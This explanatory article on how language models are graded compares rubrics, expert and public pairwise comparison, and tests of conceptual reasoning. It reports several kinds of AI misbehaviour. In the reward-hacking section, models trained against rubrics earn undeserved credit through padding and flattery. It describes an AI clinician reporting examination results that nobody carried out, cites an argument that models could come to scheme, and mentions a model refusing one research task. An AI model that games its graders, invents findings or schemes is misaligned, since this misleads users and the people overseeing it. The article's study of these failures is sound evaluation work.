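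They tested it on two collections of answer pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE has about 10,200 pairs with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share of correct choices was as follows:

| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
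| Generated from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Generated with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined, weights chosen by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Refined, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The judge did worse with quickly generated criteria than with none. On JudgeBench, it did worse than chance with them, perhaps partly because both answers often met the same generic criteria and tied. The full procedure beat the unaided judge by 6.6 points on PPE, well outside the margin of error for a set that size. Most of that gain came from better criteria and a smaller part from better weights.

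The procedure's filters are less suitable for a benchmark than for picking the better of two answers. Splitting every criterion that most samples meet makes sense for telling answers apart, but "call an ambulance" should stay in a benchmark's rubric even if every current model's answer includes it. Discarding criteria that favour a weaker model could also remove a criterion that rewards brevity, if the weaker model writes shorter answers.

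### Who writes the criteria

PPE also measures agreement with ordinary users, who may want different things from experts. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians re-judged 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. The pairs already had preference labels, mostly from users, and the physicians agreed with those labels only 60% to 64% of the time. All three physicians chose the same answer in only 55.2% of cases.

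The team took the majority choice, and GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria to explain it. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked it, and they repeated this until both agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about five minutes and $2.16 per rubric. That is cheap, but five minutes is little time for two people to study a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria, so many drafts probably received only light edits.

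The physicians' edits still had some effect. Lyu and colleagues used the rubrics to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. Its HealthBench score rose from 40.6% to 46.9% with GPT-5.1's drafts and to 51.0% with the physicians' versions. On HealthBench Hard, its score rose from 5.2% to 21.2% with the drafts and to 22.9% with the physicians' versions, so most of the improvement on Hard did not require expert editing.

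### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can only give or take points for things its author thought of. Shah and colleagues watched recordings of AI co-clinician's consultations and found that it sometimes reported results of a physical examination that nobody had carried out. It had apparently inferred them from the way such cases usually go. A list of expected steps could easily miss this.

Rubrics also tend to favour long answers. If an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting a +5 criterion and a 5% chance of triggering a −8 penalty, it gains 1.0 point and loses 0.4 on average. Including it therefore raises the expected score, even though it will usually be useless. A reader may find an answer made of such paragraphs exhausting.

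A criterion against long-windedness helps only if the grader can apply it. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, the judge recognised 70% of the replies labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional avoids this problem because a program can measure the length exactly. The right length still depends on the question, so a fixed adjustment could penalise a long answer that a complicated case needs.

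This preference for coverage makes the physicians' score of 43.7 on HealthBench Professional harder to interpret. The models may have given better advice, but the physicians may also have left out points that the rubrics rewarded because they considered them obvious or unimportant.

### Training against a rubric

The problem becomes more serious when developers use rubrics to train models. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns points, including behavior that earns them only because of grading mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises this way without a matching improvement in its work.

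Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics. They used either a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly received credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

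| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Eventually, most of the new credit given by the weaker grader was undeserved by the panel's standard. The panel could be wrong too, but HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The model trained on medical questions with the weaker grader reached 29.3% at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the score reached 31.6% at the end of training and was still rising.

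In 36% of the cases where a grader gave undeserved credit, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the answer only implied what the criterion required or left it out, and in 29% it gave something related but different. The proportions were nearly the same for both graders, although the weaker one made about seven times as many of these mistakes. Rubric authors can prevent some of the mistakes with multi-part criteria by splitting them up, for example by writing "names the drug" and "gives the dose" as separate criteria.

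Training with a stronger grader did not solve the whole problem. Judges with the rubric still preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without rubrics were also language models and may have been biased. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so the rubrics never subtracted points for doubtful claims. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against rubrics that only add points, but weaker evidence against HealthBench's rubrics, which also subtract them.

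*ClinAlign* reports better results from training on rubrics, but it also shows that a rubric score can rise a lot without a similar gain in other abilities. After training on rubrics for a larger set of medical questions, Qwen3-30B rose from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard, above o3 at 31.6%. On a separate test of medical reasoning, it rose only from 54.9 to 59.8, below o3's 63.8. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the method mainly improves helpfulness and safety. The model also rose from 33.9 to 74.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult general requests, so it had learned more than how to satisfy medical rubrics. But Arena-Hard also uses automatic grading and may reward a similar style.

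Public rubrics can also leak into training, as answer keys can. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues split HealthBench into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 others. GPT-5.1 wrote answers to the training questions with the rubrics in view, and Qwen3-4B learned to imitate them. Qwen3-4B's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, with no lasting improvement on the other 2,000. A developer who trained a model on the public rubrics could therefore raise its score by about 11 points without improving its answers to new questions.

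### Penalties, monitoring and adaptive rubrics

Supporters of rubrics have several ways to reduce these problems, of which penalties are the simplest. Penalties make padding riskier and let the rubric's author mark down answers for known dangers, but the author still has to foresee each danger. A general penalty for "any false medical claim" would cover more mistakes, but the grader would have to know which claims are false, and a rubric is supposed to reduce the need for that kind of judgement.

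*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the tricks that models learn. It says that penalties and changing rubrics can help, but that neither shows a developer when a model has started to exploit the grader. One way to find out is to add a second grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps, using both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met is a warning sign. This comparison can reveal mistakes in applying the rubric, but it can't reveal what the rubric is missing if both judges use the same one.

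Adaptive rubrics address the missing criteria by writing new ones for each comparison. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed rubric can't anticipate what will matter in a particular comparison. In its system, a model identifies the important differences between two answers and writes weighted criteria about them. The model then scores the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2, and a program takes the weighted average. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and favours the first answer by 1, while brevity has a weight of 1 and favours the second by 2. The weighted average is (3 × 1 − 1 × 2)/4 = 0.25, slightly in favour of the first answer. Separate automatic checks cover definite requirements such as a word limit.

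Choosing criteria for each pair of answers can catch a fault that nobody predicted, but it changes the expert's role. People write and revise the general guidelines, and a model decides which criteria apply to a given pair. Two answers to the same task may also be graded on different criteria, depending on which answers they are compared with, so the method loses the fixed standard that made rubrics attractive.

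Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, keep an explicit set of criteria but revise it as a model's answers change. Before adopting a new version, they test it on pairs of answers, one of which they have deliberately damaged, for example by removing required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. They choose the version with the highest score on its weakest type of damage, so that success at spotting omissions can't make up for a failure to spot padding. When Qwen3-8B used this feedback to revise its work, judges preferred the results to its ordinary answers 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the gain came from having the model revise its answer, and updating the criteria contributed only part of the rest.

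Benchmark authors could run the same damage test on a fixed rubric before publishing it. If adding an invented claim or three irrelevant paragraphs to an answer doesn't change its score, the rubric needs another criterion. Adding a criterion after release makes old and new scores incomparable unless the evaluators kept the earlier models' answers and regrade them.

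## The case for comparing whole answers side by side

A rubric's author has to decide in advance what will matter in an answer, but some evaluators think experts are better at judging finished work than at predicting what will make it good. An investor comparing two reports on Hong Kong's banks can usually say which she would rather act on, even if she couldn't have listed her reasons beforehand. She will probably notice if one report bases its recommendation on a single good quarter, though she might never have thought to write a criterion against that.

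Comparison also avoids the problem that some graders are stricter than others. If one expert gives two reports 6 and 8 out of 10 and another gives them 3 and 5, their scores differ, but they agree on which report is better.

Supporters add that a comparison has no maximum score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the advantages of its benchmark, which compares models' work with that of professionals. If models come to beat the professionals, evaluators can use stronger models' work as the baseline instead.

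### How verdicts become ratings

Counting wins doesn't produce a fair ranking, because one model may have faced weaker opponents than another. Evaluators usually correct for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A/(s_A + s_B)

A competitor with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. A program searches for the strengths that make the actual verdicts most probable, often counting a tie as half a win for each side.

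Elo ratings put these strengths on a more convenient scale. A competitor's rating, R, is 400 log₁₀ s plus a constant, which turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A leads B by 100 points. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A's chance of winning is then 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. A small lead barely raises the chance above 50%. On GDPval-AA, the version of GDPval that Artificial Analysis runs with model judges, 10 points separated first place from third in late November 2026, which gives the leader a 51% chance of beating the third-place model.

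Chess federations update players' ratings as new results come in because players' skill changes. A given version of a language model stays the same, so an evaluator can fit ratings to all the verdicts at once.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because the constant added to them is arbitrary. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890 and GPT-5.5 at 1,769 on GDPval-AA. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed them at 1,600 and 1,494 on a new version of the test. Both ratings had dropped by more than 270 points, but Claude's predicted win rate against GPT-5.5 fell only from 67% to 65%.

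The fitting method can shift ratings too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that AA-Briefcase, the firm's set of business tasks, now uses Crowd-BT, a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that also estimates how reliable the judgements are. The change altered the ratings but left the order of the models largely the same.

### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, excluding any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

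Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. At least three people reviewed each task. The published results come from a smaller set of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI has released.

Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work the model has to produce. Deliverables include spreadsheets, slide decks, engineering designs and videos. One example shown by Artificial Analysis is a request to an audio technician for a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan has to show every microphone and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A program could perhaps check that the drummer's loudspeaker is in the right place, but it would be hard to write one that judges whether a stage crew could read the plan at a glance. The median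 task in the smaller set takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

Experts in the same occupation graded the work by reading the request and the files, then ranking two or more deliverables without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt against the human version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, those comparisons would take one person about a year of full-time work. OpenAI also offers an automated grader, but still recommends human experts.

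The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### Results against human professionals

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. Patwardhan and colleagues write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure.

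Counting ties as successes slightly inflates the models' scores. If a model and a professional were equally good and tied 10% of the time, the model would win 45% of comparisons but score 55% for wins or ties. Epoch AI shows wins alone by default on its page for the benchmark and offers the combined figure as an option.

The combined figure has risen quickly since then. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025 (Arora, *GDPVAL*, 2025), and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives the April 2026 scores.

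| Date | Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

By April, then, graders preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons.

OpenAI dropped the human baseline from its later announcements. Its July table for GPT-5.6 gives Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, which compares models with each other, but no win rate against people. The September announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score at all, as EconoTimes (2026) pointed out.

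The best models of late 2026 probably beat professionals on these tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. In OpenAI's July table, Claude Fable 5 was already 266 points above GPT-5.5, enough to win 82% of comparisons between the two. But GDPval-AA's leaderboard doesn't include human work, so its ratings can't measure how much the models' lead over professionals has grown.

These results apply to tasks with clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse. In the original study, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

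### Public votes on anonymous answers

Expert comparison is slow and expensive, while public voting can collect far more verdicts at little cost. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena, where a user writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the more helpful one. The votes feed into a public leaderboard.

Unlike GDPval, this tests models on prompts that users write themselves, including casual questions that no expert would think to put in a benchmark. The prompts keep changing, so there is no fixed set for a model to memorise. Developers can still adapt their models to the kinds of question and the style of answer that are popular on the site, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that some models may have overfitted to them.

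Voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of headings and lists. Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a correction for this in 2024, called style control. It replaces the rating gap in the Elo formula with

D = (R_A − R_B) + βL

Here L measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β is the effect of length on votes. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text. The program estimates the ratings and the style effects together from all the votes.

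Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, which corresponds to a 100-point lead, and A's answers are usually longer. If the extra length accounts for 70 of those points, A's corrected lead is 30 points. The formula then predicts that A would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

The correction can also unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful information. Votes alone can't show how much of the preference for longer answers is due to their content.

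### Choosing which variant to publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) makes the more serious charge that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured developers privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period it covers. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own variants on the real site and found gains even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

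Some of this gain is luck. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs, which they aren't if a developer can discard disappointing results. If ten variants are equally good, the highest of their measured ratings will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. With a margin of error of 26 points, like those at the top of GDPval-AA, that is 20 points. A gain of 100 would require much noisier ratings or real differences in how much voters like the variants.

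Chatbot Arena's operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to all developers, and that votes collected after a release correct a lucky early score. New votes do remove luck if there are enough of them and the program stops giving weight to the old ones. They don't help if the developer chose a variant because voters like its style, since later voters will probably like it too. A developer who can try ten styles is more likely to find a popular one than a developer who tries one, even if the ten models know the same things.

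Publishing every variant's score would solve much of this problem. The operators could also discard the votes from private testing and collect new ones for the released model.

### Better does not mean good enough

A model can top a ranking just because its competitors are worse. If two answers both recommend the wrong dose of a drug, a grader can still prefer the one with the clearer explanation, which raises the rating of the model that wrote it.

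Patwardhan and colleagues had to ask other experts separately to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The experts most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23% of the ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work to be better than the human version.

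The study lists a win rate of 39% for GPT-5. If the model lost the other 61% of comparisons, roughly 18% of all its work was unfit to use, and about 2% was dangerous or harmful. Those figures don't include any unusable work that won because the human version was worse. A model whose losing work was all usable could have had the same win rate.

Comparing models with professionals does make the result easier to interpret, because people already pay for the professionals' work. Patwardhan and colleagues use it to estimate how much time a model could save. Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

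T = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the time the model takes, R the time to review its work, H the time to do the task by hand, and w the model's win rate. On average, R was 109 minutes and H was 404. GPT-5 took only about 4 or 5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected total is about 360 minutes, 11% less than a person working alone would take. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, but reviewing its work and redoing the failures removes most of that advantage.

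If a model with GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% took about as long as GPT-5 and its work was no harder to review, the total would fall to about 175 minutes. You can't make this kind of estimate from an Elo rating against other models. The calculation leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, and it assumes that the professional's own version is always good enough.

### Changing the competitors or the voters

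A win rate depends heavily on the opponent. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the model GLM 5.2 with two sets of human work on the 220 open GDPval tasks, one by professionals working alone and one by professionals who had used AI, with another model as judge. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the unaided work about twice as often as the AI-assisted work, although its own deliverables were the same in both comparisons. Since many professionals now use AI, a high score against unaided work may overstate how often a model would improve on what an employer already gets.

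Elo ratings take the strength of opponents into account, but they can still change when a new competitor arrives. Suppose A and B each win 50 of their 100 comparisons against each other, so their ratings are equal. An evaluator then adds C, which loses 90 out of 100 comparisons to A and 60 out of 100 to B. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model puts A about 77 points ahead of B and gives A a 61% chance of beating B, although the two are still tied head to head. The model assigns each competitor a single strength, so it can't represent that A is unusually good against C.

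Changing the voters can reverse a ranking. Suppose A writes detailed answers, B writes short ones, and each voter always prefers one kind. If 70% of voters prefer detail, A leads by 147 points. If the site then attracts busier people and that share falls to 40%, B leads by 70. Both rankings are accurate for the people who voted. A developer choosing a model for its customers would need to know which group of voters they resemble.

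### What graders notice

The case for comparison depends on people being able to recognise better work, but two human experts agreed only 71% of the time on GDPval. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study agreed about as often. All three agreed in 55.2% of cases and two of the three must have agreed in the rest, so two physicians picked at random would agree about 70% of the time.

If experts make independent mistakes and all comparisons are equally hard, 71% agreement means each expert picks the better work about 82% of the time. Many disagreements probably involve work of similar quality, where the choice matters less. Averaging over many comparisons reduces random mistakes, but it can't remove a preference that most graders share.

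Appearance seems to be one such preference. In the original GDPval study, experts praised Claude Opus 4.1 mainly for formatting and layout and GPT-5 mainly for accuracy, and Claude came first overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 45% to 48% of comparisons on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Layout may not explain the whole gap, because the plain-text tasks come from different occupations. But a client would be right to care about the layout of a slide deck, since it is part of the job.

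More recent results also show comparisons and other tests ranking models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA, although it scored 69% to Sol's 60% on office workflows checked by a program. Astra took 24 steps per GDPval task, while Sol took 45. Astra may have polished its deliverables less, or the two tests may require different skills. The graders on GDPval-AA are themselves models, which can be biased.

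Quick public votes are more likely than expert comparisons to reward a confident mistake. A GDPval grader has the source files and spends over an hour with them, while a visitor to Chatbot Arena can vote after glancing at the answers. Someone who asks about a drug interaction because they don't know the answer will have trouble noticing a confident mistake, and may well prefer it to a correct answer full of qualifications.

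In Lyu and colleagues' data, physicians agreed 60% to 64% of the time with labels that came mostly from ordinary users, while two physicians agreed with each other about 70% of the time. This suggests that the users' choices on those medical questions were only modestly worse than a physician's. The average could still hide a small number of dangerous answers that users liked, and a leaderboard would count those votes the same as any others.

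## The case for scoring arguments, consistency and results

Answer keys, rubrics and comparisons all grade a finished answer. Some evaluators think that when nobody can check the answer, they should check something closely related to it. For example, nobody can check today whether an investor should buy a particular bank's shares, but an expert can judge whether an objection to buying them is sound, and a program can detect whether a model has contradicted itself about the bank's prospects. In a few years, evaluators can use the share price to see how the advice turned out.

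### Tests for work without feedback

The Conceptual Reasoning Index covers the first two of these checks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, released it with Anthropic in August 2026. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) write that they hope AI will help people reduce the risks of advanced AI. For much of that work, such as reasoning about how to govern AI, no practical experiment would show whether an answer is right. Developers train models mostly on tasks with plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models tend to be worse at other tasks. The paper cites the evaluator METR, which found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts. Cooper and colleagues want to improve this kind of reasoning before AI becomes dangerous in other ways, and they need to measure it to do so.

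In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current models are safe in large part because they are weak at conceptual reasoning. williawa holds that models are already somewhat misaligned, and that better abstract reasoning could turn this misalignment into scheming, in which a model covertly works towards its own goals. This is an argument against training models to do well on the index, but a developer who fears the skill still has a good reason to measure it.

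### How experts rate an argument

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) makes up 60% of the index. It contains 560 texts, each defending a position on a subject such as philosophy, decision theory or AI risk, and 1,461 arguments against those texts. The model judges how good each argument is.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version with 951 arguments and explains the idea behind it. Philosophers still disagree about whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall, is correct. But both sides can agree that cases where intuition conflicts with utilitarianism are a serious objection, and that puzzles about infinite amounts of good hardly matter to someone who has defended the view only for a finite world.

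Raters give each argument seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the attacked claims were false, and strength is how far the argument refutes those claims. Four other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material and whether the argument sticks to a single issue. For the overall score, raters multiply strength by centrality, then adjust the result for things like insight and mistakes.

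Suppose a position is that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y are independent, each with a 50% chance of being true. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. If X were false, that chance would fall to 50%, a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5, and the product of centrality and strength is 1/6. A direct calculation gives the same result, since with X at 25% the chance of Z is 62.5%, which is a sixth lower than 75%.

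Raters often divide the same product differently between strength and centrality. If an argument shows that a voting system fails some unimportant test, one rater may call it a weak attack on a central claim and another a strong attack on a minor one. Cooper and colleagues therefore try to settle disagreements only about the product, not about strength or centrality alone.

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One argument against this is that the first premise already contains an "ought", although that premise only describes what somebody believes. Three raters gave this argument overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a second argument, that anyone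 who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true has already endorsed her moral ones.

The raters only had to identify which premise the argument depended on, so they didn't have to agree on whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions.

Rating a short position and argument takes about 5 to 15 minutes. The rating screen hides the author, although Cooper and colleagues admit that a reader can often recognise a language model's writing. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the argument, and either can add a revised rating if the other noticed something they missed.

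According to Epoch AI, which publishes the results, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that overrates every argument by the same amount therefore loses no points. This may be deliberate, since measures of absolute error can reward a model for guessing the average. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower mean squared error than a rater who gave every argument the dataset's average score of just over 0.3.

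### One rater's judgement

Based on how closely the experts agree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with the best possible judgement would score about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings contain noise. If the noise is random, this limit implies that the ratings have a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85²).

Emery Cooper, the first author, gave most of those ratings and rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 arguments have more than one. The other 782 or more, over half, have a single rating, which is nearly always hers.

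The best evidence that Cooper's ratings are sound comes from a trial with 52 arguments from the 2025 version. Four people rated all of them, two others rated some, and the group then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. On a weighted mix of the seven scores, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by an average of 0.12, which fell to 0.08 after she double-checked her work. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17.

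So Cooper's ratings are in line with her colleagues', and double-checking noticeably improves them. This doesn't show how philosophers outside the group would rate the same arguments. The raters were told to change their minds only for reasons to do with the argument itself, but hours of discussion could still have led them to read arguments in similar ways. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

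One of their unresolved disagreements shows how much an answer key can depend on who does the rating. The raters were scoring an argument against the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. The argument was that it would be odd to call a person unfree if their government had removed their legs, but not if they had been born without legs. Three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 overall, while Cooper gave it 0.35. The average is 0.63, but the score in the answer key would have been 0.35 if Cooper had been the only rater. The raters disagreed about how compelling the example was, and further discussion couldn't settle that.

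A model might also get some of its score by recognising writing styles. In the 2025 version, arguments written by language models were disproportionately weak and long arguments by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model that simply preferred the researchers' prose would have scored fairly well.

LMCA also doesn't test whether a model can come up with good arguments or draw the right conclusion from a set of them, both of which a useful research assistant would have to do. A model that rates arguments correctly can still fail at either. The researchers have a way to test the first ability. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after seeing the existing arguments with their human ratings. They hope to add this test to the index.

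### Whether a model agrees with itself

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) accounts for 20% of the index. It doesn't need expert ratings, because it only checks whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent.

Suppose A is the claim that a digital copy of a human brain would be conscious, and B is the claim that deleting the copy would be wrong. A model gives A a probability of 40%. A separate instance of the same model, which hasn't seen that answer, gives 50% to "A and B". This can't be right, because A is true whenever A and B are both true. In full:

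P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

With the model's figures, the last term would have to be −10%, and a probability can't be negative.

The mistake would also lose money. Someone who treated both figures as fair prices would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A and B are both true, and would sell for 40 cents a ticket worth $1 if A is true. They would lose 10 cents on the two trades. If both claims are true, the payouts cancel out, and if A is false, neither ticket pays, so the loss stays at 10 cents. If A is true and B is false, they owe another dollar.

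An evaluator can catch this contradiction without having any view about digital minds. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Cooper and colleagues consider inconsistency on a set of questions a good sign that nobody should trust the model's reasoning on that set by default.

Passing the check proves much less. If one model gives A 95% and "not A" 5%, and another gives the reverse, both are consistent, but at least one is badly wrong. A model can also pass some checks by answering 50% to everything. This satisfies the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A, and the rule that A and "not A" add up to 100%, but it fails the equation above, because 50% plus 50% isn't 50%. A test therefore needs several kinds of constraint. ACCoRD has 18, some of them about how a model ranks its preferences.

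Language models generated nearly 14,000 constraints for ACCoRD, and an automated process checked them. The index uses only the 567 that researchers also approved by hand. Since a program can do the scoring, a developer could easily train a model to be more consistent, and if Wei's argument about checkable tasks is right, somebody probably will. The model might then hold the same mistaken views more consistently.

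### The checkable part and the overall scores

The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions with an ordinary answer key. The questions cover decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and focus on cases where one agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. In the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to leave the open one, and nothing otherwise.

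Philosophers disagree about what the player should do, but they can agree on what a given theory recommends. Evidential decision theory treats each choice as evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The theory therefore recommends one box, and a question about that calculation has a right answer. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend taking one box. The index excludes the questions about attitudes.

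| Part | Items in the index | Standard | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 arguments | Experts' ratings | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 567 constraints | Rules of logic and probability | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | 407 questions | Answer key | 20% | About 100 |

The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100), on a scale where random guessing scores 0. On 10 August 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 ± 2.1 points. It beat Claude Fable 5, which does better on many other benchmarks.

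Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so DTBench can no longer distinguish much between the leading models. It still contributes nearly 20 points to the total of a model that scores this high. Almost all the remaining room for improvement is in LMCA and ACCoRD, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027. They plan to retire saturated parts of the index and add new ones.

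### Research judgement measured in computing time

Evaluators can sometimes test a model's judgement by acting on it and observing what happens. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this for AI research in *TasteVal*. They gave models eight private problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning language models, and measured how well the models designed experiments and learned from the results.

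The model being tested describes an experiment to a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes all the code, runs the experiment on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, at least two on each problem. The best human attempt on each problem serves as the baseline.

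The result is a "compute multiplier", the computing time the expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the time the model needed. The two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score. If the expert's final score after 40 hours is one the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score after 40 hours is one the expert reached after 4, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1. They combine the multipliers from different problems with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one problem and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

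Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, based on seven of the eight problems because it refused to work on the other. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously between problems. The model probably uses computing time better than the best of a few experts, but the test is too imprecise to show how much better.

The choice of measure also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. One likely reason is that progress slows towards the end of an attempt, so a model that finds slightly better solutions may pass the expert's final score many hours earlier.

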